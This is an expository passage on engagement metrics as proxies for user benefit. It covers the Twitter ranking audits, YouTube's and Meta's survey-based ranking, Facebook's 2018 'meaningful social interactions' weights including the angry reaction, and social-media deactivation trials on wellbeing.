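Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, visits are longest exactly where their value to the user reaches zero. A company that measures only visit length would therefore think it was improving the product until the user left. In this model the user's benefit declines gradually and the proxy collapses, whereas in the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, true reward fell suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

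Visits can also lengthen for a good reason. If p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, the user again views 14 items per visit but gets a net value of 7 instead of 1. The two cases look the same in data on visit length. Content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable. If v is 1.5 + 0.4p, the net value rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8, while visits get longer throughout. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models.

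The model also allows for a gap even when users aren't impulsive, if content holds their interest for longer but gives them less value per item. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users, so these failures don't depend on greed. They also assume that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth and that browsing doesn't become a habit. Both assumptions are doubtful.

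Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing engagement with surveys to find out whether people use a platform because they value it or because they find it hard to stop. If product changes that raise engagement also tend to raise users' ratings, engagement is a fair guide for changes of that kind. If those changes tend to lower ratings, the company should rely on engagement less. As with any proxy tested against past experiments, the company has to check that the agreement isn't due to chance differences between groups of users.

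A finer test they propose is whether longer visits get better ratings than shorter ones. In the model, value eventually rises with visit length if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater. But a platform can pass this test and still harm its users. In the table's third row, q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, so among visits of more than about nine items, the longer ones are on average more valuable. Yet the hooking content has already removed four-fifths of the user's original benefit. Comparing versions of the product would reveal this loss, and so would asking users how long they had meant to stay, since they wanted 10 of the 14 items in that row.

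### Twitter users rate their own timelines

In an external study, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' ratings. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker selected for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second timeline already reflects whom the user chose to follow, so differences between the two come from the ranker's further selection.

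Participants read the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility toward an opposing side (out-group animosity), and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the answers varied across the chronological timeline.

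| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

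Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. Yet users rated the ranked timeline barely higher overall and clearly lower for politics.

The overall rating doesn't reveal the political result because most tweets people see aren't political. If a fifth of tweets were political and SD units were comparable across topics, other tweets would need to gain only 0.12 SD for the average to be +0.06, since 0.2 × (−0.18) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.06. A company tracking average satisfaction would record a small success. The ranker may be good at finding funny or interesting posts and bad at choosing political ones, perhaps because angry political posts get replies whether or not readers welcome the anger.

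Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common.

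When users say which tweets they want, their answers depend partly on who wrote them. A Democrat who sees a Republican insulting Democrats will usually not want more such tweets, and leaving them out removes both the hostility and a Republican author. The same reader may be happy to see a Democrat insulting Republicans. A timeline ranked by these answers gives each reader what they say they want, but it does little for the social goal of having people insult each other less. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing readers more from their own side. However, that rule was the designer's choice and users hadn't asked for it.

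The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranker had selected half of them. A real platform could look for civil posts from political opponents, which were probably scarce in such a small pool. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Milli and colleagues also observed the ranker at a single point in time, so they couldn't see whether users' ratings would first rise and then fall as a platform optimized harder for engagement.

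### A week on each feed

Ratings of single tweets may not reflect how people feel about the service as a whole. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed 243 users of X (formerly Twitter) for three weeks in late 2023. After a week of ordinary use, their software restricted each person to the algorithmic timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another, in random order.

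On the algorithmic timeline, participants loaded about 700 more tweets in the week than on the chronological one, and liked, shared or commented on about 20 more. Their satisfaction with the platform was nearly the same, at 3.21 out of 5 on the algorithmic timeline and 3.23 on the chronological one. The earlier audit also found a large change in behaviour with almost no change in what people said. Participants were more satisfied in the first week, at 3.38, when they could still switch between timelines. Many did switch, so they may have missed having the choice. But that week always came first, so their satisfaction could also have declined for other reasons.

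Wang and colleagues found that news on the algorithmic timeline came from less extreme sources than news on the chronological one. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding on partisanship, but the two audits measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored the outlets that tweets linked to, and few tweets linked to any, while Milli and colleagues asked readers about the tweets themselves. An angry comment with no link would therefore count only in Milli and colleagues' audit. Twitter also changed its ranker between that audit and the later one by Wang and colleagues.

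*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how young adults explain differences between what they engage with and what they say they want. Participants aged 18 to 24 spent a minute reacting to eight posts in a mock feed, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news in the feed but then gave that type of post one coin or none. They deliberately excluded people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. The criterion was also lenient, since one coin is only slightly below the average of 1.25 per post.

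In the interviews, each participant built a news feed for an imaginary person from 15 posts. These feeds were less similar than random selections to a feed ordered by the posts' original engagement counts. They contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, whereas Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline had cut posts from the other political side. One likely reason is that participants were choosing for someone else, and people may recommend politically balanced news to a stranger without wanting it in their own feed.

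### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's engineers came to distrust engagement in stages, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering. By 2011 they knew that clicks were a poor sign of interest. A tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising thumbnails and find only other fans talking about the match. YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

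YouTube defended the change at the time in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, arguing that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also mentioned that more watching creates more opportunities for revenue. Watch time rose immediately, as expected after tuning the system to raise it, but the increase didn't show that viewers were happier.

Goodrow later gave himself as a counterexample, since he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If someone gives three stars to a 40-minute video and five stars to a 20-minute one, watch time is 60 minutes and valued watchtime is 20. Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing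 ratings and kept some real answers out of the training data to check its accuracy. According to Fortune (2019), a spokeswoman said the recommender shifted its focus to satisfaction in 2016, about four years after the switch to watch time.

YouTube then found cases where it didn't want to follow satisfaction either. Goodrow said that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, the company relies on human evaluators to judge the quality of information, and it trains another model to extend their judgments to all videos. After YouTube began demoting conspiracy videos and similar material in 2019, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations outside their subscriptions fell by 70%. This drop shows that the demotion worked as intended, but it doesn't show whether viewers were better off. Goodrow gives no figures for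 how much satisfaction rose after any of the changes.

YouTube's help pages now list two goals for its recommender, helping people find videos they want to watch and increasing long-term viewer satisfaction. A YouTube director recently told PPC Land that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes, which adds to watch time but leaves the viewer annoyed.

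### Meta trains a model on survey answers

In January 2026 Meta described a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that asks randomly chosen users to rate how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether the rating will be favourable, mainly from the engagement predictions that the main ranker already makes. Most of the information therefore still comes from users' behaviour, but the survey answers determine how the model uses it.

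Meta compared this model with the rules of thumb it had previously used to guess users' interests. The new model raised precision, the share of identified matches that users agreed with, from 48.3% to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered matches, up from 45.4%.

The predicted answer adjusts the engagement score without replacing it. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) gives the formula for a similar system at Meta, based on a survey question that asks users whether they would return to see more posts like the one they had just seen. The system adds a fixed bonus when the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76. It subtracts a penalty when the chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows with the shortfall. Between those thresholds, the score stays the same. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the penalty is half the shortfall. The friend's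 travel video from the earlier example, with a predicted chance of 0.80, rises from 1.4 to 1.5. The political insult, with a predicted chance of 0.08, loses 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.08) = 0.15 and drops from 1.6 to 1.45, so the travel video now ranks above it.

In an A/B test on over 10 million users, Meta found that the Reels system raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84%, and raised total engagement by 5.2%. This result shows that a single change can increase both engagement and satisfaction.

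These are Meta's own figures, and outsiders can't check them. The 48.3% describes the old heuristics for guessing interests, not engagement ranking, so it doesn't mean that users disliked half of what an engagement-based feed showed them. The higher ratings are not a fully independent test, because the new system was trained on answers to much the same question. A video can also match someone's interests without doing them any good. For example, a person trying to give up gambling might truthfully say that betting clips match their interests very well.

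The test also changed the survey term and measured the effect on engagement. A company that instead raised engagement and measured the effect on ratings could get a different answer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, better content raises both, while content that is merely harder to stop consuming raises only engagement. The result suggests that Meta had room for improvements that raised both, but it can't show that earlier gains in engagement had also pleased users.

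### Surveys are proxies too

Survey answers may themselves be only a proxy, since they depend on the question asked. Bakhshi and colleagues asked users in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to return for more posts like it. Each question went to a separate sample and received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Across types of content, the answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those about time well spent and 0.58 with those about interests. The questions overlap, but rankers tuned to different ones would produce slightly different feeds.

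The company also has to choose among the questions. Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well each answer helped predict whether the user would come back the next day. Adding the question about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the other two made no significant difference. A platform that wants people to return has good reason to prefer that question. But "Was this video worth your time?" is arguably closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by a considered preference. It may have failed to improve the predictions because people come back for videos that weren't worth their time, or just because it is a noisy question.

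When Bakhshi and colleagues tuned a ranker to the question about returning, sessions per user rose by only 0.03% in a 14-day test, with a margin of error almost as large. Users also marked posts as "not interested" 2.6% less often and reported posts 1.36% less often.

YouTube and Meta use models to predict survey answers, and these predictions can differ from what users would say. The models work like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, so a ranker that optimized hard for their predictions could start to favour videos that they overrate. This risk is somewhat lower for the companies because they keep collecting new answers, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies were fixed. Meta also says its boost is modest, which keeps the optimization pressure on the survey model low.

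A survey can reveal a gap between engagement and the true objective even if it measures that objective imperfectly, as long as its errors differ from engagement's. Someone who replies angrily to a political tweet raises its engagement score, but can still tell a researcher that they don't want more like it. A company that records only engagement would miss this disagreement. The disagreement doesn't settle which measure is right, because people may answer as the reader they would like to be, and a tweet they would rather not have seen may have contained something they needed to know.

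Asking about one video at a time can miss regret about the whole session. Suppose someone watches forty short videos before bed, gives most of them four stars, and regrets the evening because they had meant to sleep. They could rate every video honestly, and valued watch time would still count nearly the whole session as a success. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question misses the wider context of a session. To measure the effect of the whole evening, researchers have to ask about someone's overall use or compare people who keep using a platform with people who stop, as deactivation trials do.

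## Facebook's 2018 weighting of reactions, comments and shares

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). This metric gave each post points for its likes, comments and shares, and more points when the people involved were close. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen people's bonds with friends and family and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it.

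Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used such documents to describe a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Employees feared that people would eventually leave. They never established the cause, but suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends. Facebook therefore wanted MSI to improve both users' well-being and its own engagement figures. More comments would look like success on both goals, even if many were insults.

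### Setting the weights in a month

Facebook chose its new goal in November 2017 and had a first set of weights by the end of December. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook's data scientists also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write after each kind of feedback.

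| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for an RSVP, which they put at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

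Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes, which are worth 100 points. An insulting political post gets 20 angry reactions and five significant comments, which are worth 20 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 250 points. The post scores higher even though at most 25 people responded to it. If they are all strangers to the author, the multiplier cuts the post's score to 75, which is lower than the photo's score if the photo's likes come from friends who count in full. If they belong to the same group as the author, the post still scores 125. The multipliers therefore limited the reward for provoking strangers, but did much less to limit the reward for quarrels between people who knew each other.

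The ranker had to score posts before these interactions happened, so it used predictions of them in the kind of weighted sum described earlier. Better predictions would not have fixed the weights. The survey covered the people giving and receiving feedback, and the experiments measured what made people post more. Neither measured whether someone scrolling past an argument was glad to have seen it. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, similarly pointed out to Metz that the internal note on the weights didn't mention any survey about the content of posts or comments.

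Facebook also departed from some of the answers it did collect. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet Facebook gave a reshare with a few words of text the same weight as a substantial comment.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that significant research had gone into MSI and that the company had run three tests before launch, trying the scale at various strengths on a subset of users. She also said MSI wasn't a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

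### More interaction in a feed that users rated worse

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, however, describes an internal note from November 2019 that says time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018. The accounts may differ because they refer to different measures of time or to different tests.

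Over the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company had therefore noticed a gap between its proxy metric and its objective within months of launch. The surveys can't show that MSI caused the decline, since users may have become unhappy with their feeds for other reasons. The change also had some benefits. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the posts from close connections were more trustworthy. But the researchers concluded that the harm from giving reshares and comments extra weight was greater than these benefits.

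That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook. But a Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a controversial subject could produce both. Even so, a publisher who noticed the pattern would have had a reason to choose controversial subjects.

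MSI also became less useful to the company. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September the company was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions.

### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five alternatives to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), starting in 2017 the ranker treated each of them as worth five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes a little more effort than tapping "like", so it probably signals a stronger response. The company also tended to give new features high weights to encourage people to use them.

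Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced a message in which an employee asked at the time whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with controversial posts instead of agreeable ones. A colleague replied that it was possible. The angry face was especially ambiguous because people also used it to object to a post. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it when they disliked something, although the ranker would then show them similar posts more often.

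In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each of its five emoji reactions to four times that of a like. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The finding was a good reason to stop treating an angry reaction as a recommendation, but it didn't make the reaction a reliable sign of a bad post. Accurate reporting of a massacre also makes readers angry, and one employee pointed out that anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

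In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus could not determine from the documents where the company used it or how well it worked. That year a data scientist found a weakness in demotion. Facebook typically demoted a post by halving its score, but scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion and would still reach the top of anyone's feed after being halved.

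From July 2019, employees proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Late that year they suggested keeping love and sad at four likes, because those reactions appeared less often on harmful posts. The company rejected the plan at the last minute, so an angry reaction was still worth four likes. An employee later explained that the company had been wary of treating some emotions as better than others.

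In 2020, further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes and then, in September, decided to reduce the angry reaction's weight to zero. Employees had also considered a weight of 0.5 and, according to a planning document that Metz quotes, asked the communications staff which figure would be easier to defend in public.

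The table applies each weight to the political insult from the earlier example, with its five comments still worth 30 points apiece.

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Score of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 250 |
| 2018 | 4 | 230 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 180 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 150 |

Even after Facebook removed the angry reaction from the formula, the insult outranked the baby photo with 100 likes, because most of the insult's points came from comments. The formula still rewarded posts that started arguments.

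The cut still seems to have helped. Merrill and Oremus report that the company's data scientists found users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook had delayed the cut, or at least resisted related changes, partly to protect engagement, which apparently wasn't at risk here. But the article doesn't say how large these effects were or how long the researchers measured them. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time. Single-character comments, which had counted for as much as 15 likes, stopped counting, and the weight of a love reaction rose to two likes.

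Some critics thought the newspaper coverage exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger when the fivefold weight had applied to all the new reactions. Reason magazine noted that people clicked love about 11 billion times a week and angry only 429 million times. At five points each, love would contribute 55 billion points a week and angry about 2 billion, compared with 63 billion from likes. The angry reaction therefore probably had little influence on the average feed, which may explain why activity didn't change when its weight went to zero. These totals are weaker evidence against the finding about misinformation, because the ranker scores posts one at a time and angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post.

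### Corrections judged by engagement

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, also wanted to change how the ranker treated reshares. One term in the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this term for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

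Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was thus using the proxy to judge a correction to the proxy. If the formula gives points for comments on inflammatory reshares, any change that removes those reshares will tend to lower MSI, and will lower it further the more arguments it prevents.

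A year later, Facebook (2021) described its standards differently in written answers to the US Senate, saying that it would not consider the responsible organization successful if a change increased both engagement and problematic content. This is compatible with Stepanov's memo, because a company can refuse to count such a change as a success and still be unwilling to lose engagement by undoing it.

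A later experiment gives a clearer view of the trade-off. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe a project whose results Facebook employees posted internally that November. The company had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to get the second answer. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then tested two ways of demoting them:

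- The first version demoted the predicted posts strongly. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often.
- The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed and did not reduce sessions or time spent.

Facebook approved the second version. According to an internal summary, the first results were good except for a decrease in sessions, which led the team to try a different approach. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

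Microsoft's experimenters had chosen sessions per user as the better measure of whether people were satisfied with Bing. At Facebook, a similar measure fell when the feed contained fewer posts that users objected to. One possible reason is that people sometimes open a social network to check on an argument, even if they open a search engine more often when it works. The drop could also mean that users enjoyed the feed less. The survey asked whether posts were bad for the world, and someone can want to read a post despite thinking it is.

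The drop might also have been temporary, since the effect on activity of demoting low-quality content reversed during Facebook's two-year holdout test. Roose and colleagues don't report how long the tests of the two versions ran. If the tests were short, the company could have rejected a version that would eventually have raised sessions.

### Estimating the effect of the whole change

These findings cover parts of MSI, and none is an estimate of the whole 2018 change's effect on users. Gruen and Townes (2018), in *Facebook Friends?*, studied its effect on traffic to nonprofit publishers, a much narrower question. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how much MSI added to those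 divisions.

Facebook had better evidence than it published. The list of leaked documents in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) includes two about an internal experiment on users' overall response after Facebook adjusted MSI in mid-2018. One title refers to a survey of a ranking holdout. The news reports by Hagey and Horwitz, Merrill and Oremus, and Metz don't mention its results. The leaked documents are also a selection, mostly of employees' posts to one another, and a former integrity worker argued in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that outsiders easily misread such posts.

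Even a perfect holdout would have missed one of the effects that most worried Facebook's researchers, a change in what political parties posted. In April 2019 the researchers reported this change in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame the algorithm for their own choices. But if the accounts are right, users in the holdout saw the more negative posts too, because a party writes the same posts for everyone, and comparing them with other users would make MSI look less harmful than it was.

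Facebook's tests before launch had the same weakness, because publishers and parties had little reason to adapt to a formula that applied to a small share of their audience. The tests therefore still used posts written for the old ranking. To measure the adaptation, Facebook would have had to introduce MSI in some countries several months before others and compare what parties and publishers in each group began to post.

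## Social media use and measured wellbeing

When Facebook changed its feed in 2018, Zuckerberg said he wanted to improve people's well-being. Comment counts and ratings of single posts don't measure that. Researchers have tried to measure it more directly, mostly by asking people how they feel after some time away from a platform. People often cite the results when arguing about algorithms, but they tend to conflate three questions that need different experiments.

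Nearly all the good evidence on social media and wellbeing concerns the effect of using a platform, not the effect of how it ranks content. Researchers can measure the effect of use by removing access for randomly chosen users, or by comparing places that got the platform earlier with places that got it later. To test whether engagement-based ranking affects wellbeing, they need two groups who both keep the platform but see differently ordered feeds. Testing whether stronger optimization for engagement lowers wellbeing requires several groups, each with a feed more strongly optimized than the last.

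### Paying people to stay away

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with a control group, they spent less time online and more time watching TV alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) in *Digital addiction*. After the experiment, the people who had deactivated Facebook used it less and valued it less.

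That trial analysed about 1,600 people. Before the 2020 presidential election, academics and Meta employees ran two much larger trials, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

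In each trial, 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

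Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. Both figures are for people who stayed off the platform. On a typical day, 15–20% of those paid to stay off for six weeks used it anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups. For Facebook, the unscaled difference is about 0.052 SD.

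These changes are small. Averaged over the two platforms and three feelings, the improvement was 0.038 points on the original scale, equivalent to 3.8% of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" while nobody else changed. Seven earlier experiments found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, but two of the most extreme results, 0.02 and 0.47, came from samples of about 150 people.

The results are harder to interpret because people spent much of the freed time on other apps. On the phones researchers could track, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only about 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but about as long on their phones as before. Some of the time went to TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter. So the Instagram trial compared Instagram with a mixture of other apps, several of which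 also rank content by predicted engagement. If these ranking systems were all as harmful as Instagram's, the trial would find no effect of leaving Instagram.

### Facebook's spread across colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied what happened when whole communities joined Facebook. Paying one person to leave, by contrast, doesn't change what that person's friends do. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had an average of 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

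Braghieri and colleagues combined the dates on which colleges got access to Facebook with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. Their main estimate, from 359,827 survey responses, is that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 0.077 and 0.137.

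A separate sample of students answered both the survey's questions and a standard screening test for depression, which made it possible to convert the survey results into rates of depression. The effect was equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. It was larger for students who might feel they compared badly with their peers, such as those living off campus, and it grew with time after Facebook's arrival.

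More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, so its rollout was not random. But before it arrived, student mental health had followed similar trends at colleges that got it early and those that got it late, which supports comparing them.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Effect of the platform on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Facebook trial | 1,637 people | Four weeks off, against ordinary use | −0.09 SD |
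| 2020 Facebook trial | 17,802 people at the final survey | Six weeks off, against one | −0.060 SD |
| 2020 Instagram trial | 13,480 people at the final survey | Six weeks off, against one | −0.041 SD |
| Spread across colleges, 2004–2005 | 359,827 survey responses | Colleges with Facebook, against colleges without it | −0.085 SD |

The four figures come from different questionnaires and populations, so their order means little. The effect is in the same direction in all four, and roughly the same size.

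During the college rollout, Facebook had no news feed. Students looked up one another's profiles, and Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came mainly from unfavourable comparisons with other people's social lives. If so, a platform can lower wellbeing without ranking content, so finding that a modern platform lowers wellbeing doesn't show that its ranking algorithm is responsible.

### The sceptical case

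Even if all these estimates are right, the effects may not matter much. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improved wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook. The 2020 trials also found no significant difference between heavy and light users in how much they gained from leaving, though heavy users should have gained more if time on Facebook were itself the problem.

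The measurements are also self-reports by people who knew what the experiment was about. Someone who has read that social media is bad for you may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. The one-week break for the control group reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. The college study is less vulnerable because students answered a general health survey that didn't mention Facebook. It found an effect of similar size, which answers this objection fairly well.

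The samples were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook trial, and fewer than 0.2% ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's users in race, education, party and platform use, but people willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week may differ from other users in ways that weighting cannot correct.

Some users may be harmed more than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other group. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook, by contrast, improved the index more among people over 35 than among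 younger people.

Five weeks is also a short time, and the effect of everyone leaving could be quite different from the effect of one person leaving. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. Simple correlations are not a reliable way to fill this gap. In the 2020 data, the usual methods of comparing heavier and lighter users, or following the same users over time, gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

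### Time that people would not have chosen in advance

Even if a platform barely affects mood, time spent on it may be a poor measure of its value. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) estimated how much of their use people would have chosen in advance to avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

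In a test of whether social media use is habit-forming, a random group of participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the experiment let another random group set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which suggests that some participants didn't expect to stop when they meant to without them.

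The researchers then modeled how habit and self-control interact, and concluded that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because using an app less today also makes it less tempting later. Of the 56-minute reduction, 34% remained in the next three weeks and 21% in the following three. If the remainder keeps shrinking at that rate, each minute of lasting restraint eventually removes 1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + … ≈ 1.9 minutes, which gives a rough total of 22 × 1.9, or about 42 minutes. The full model's estimate is 48 because it makes further assumptions.

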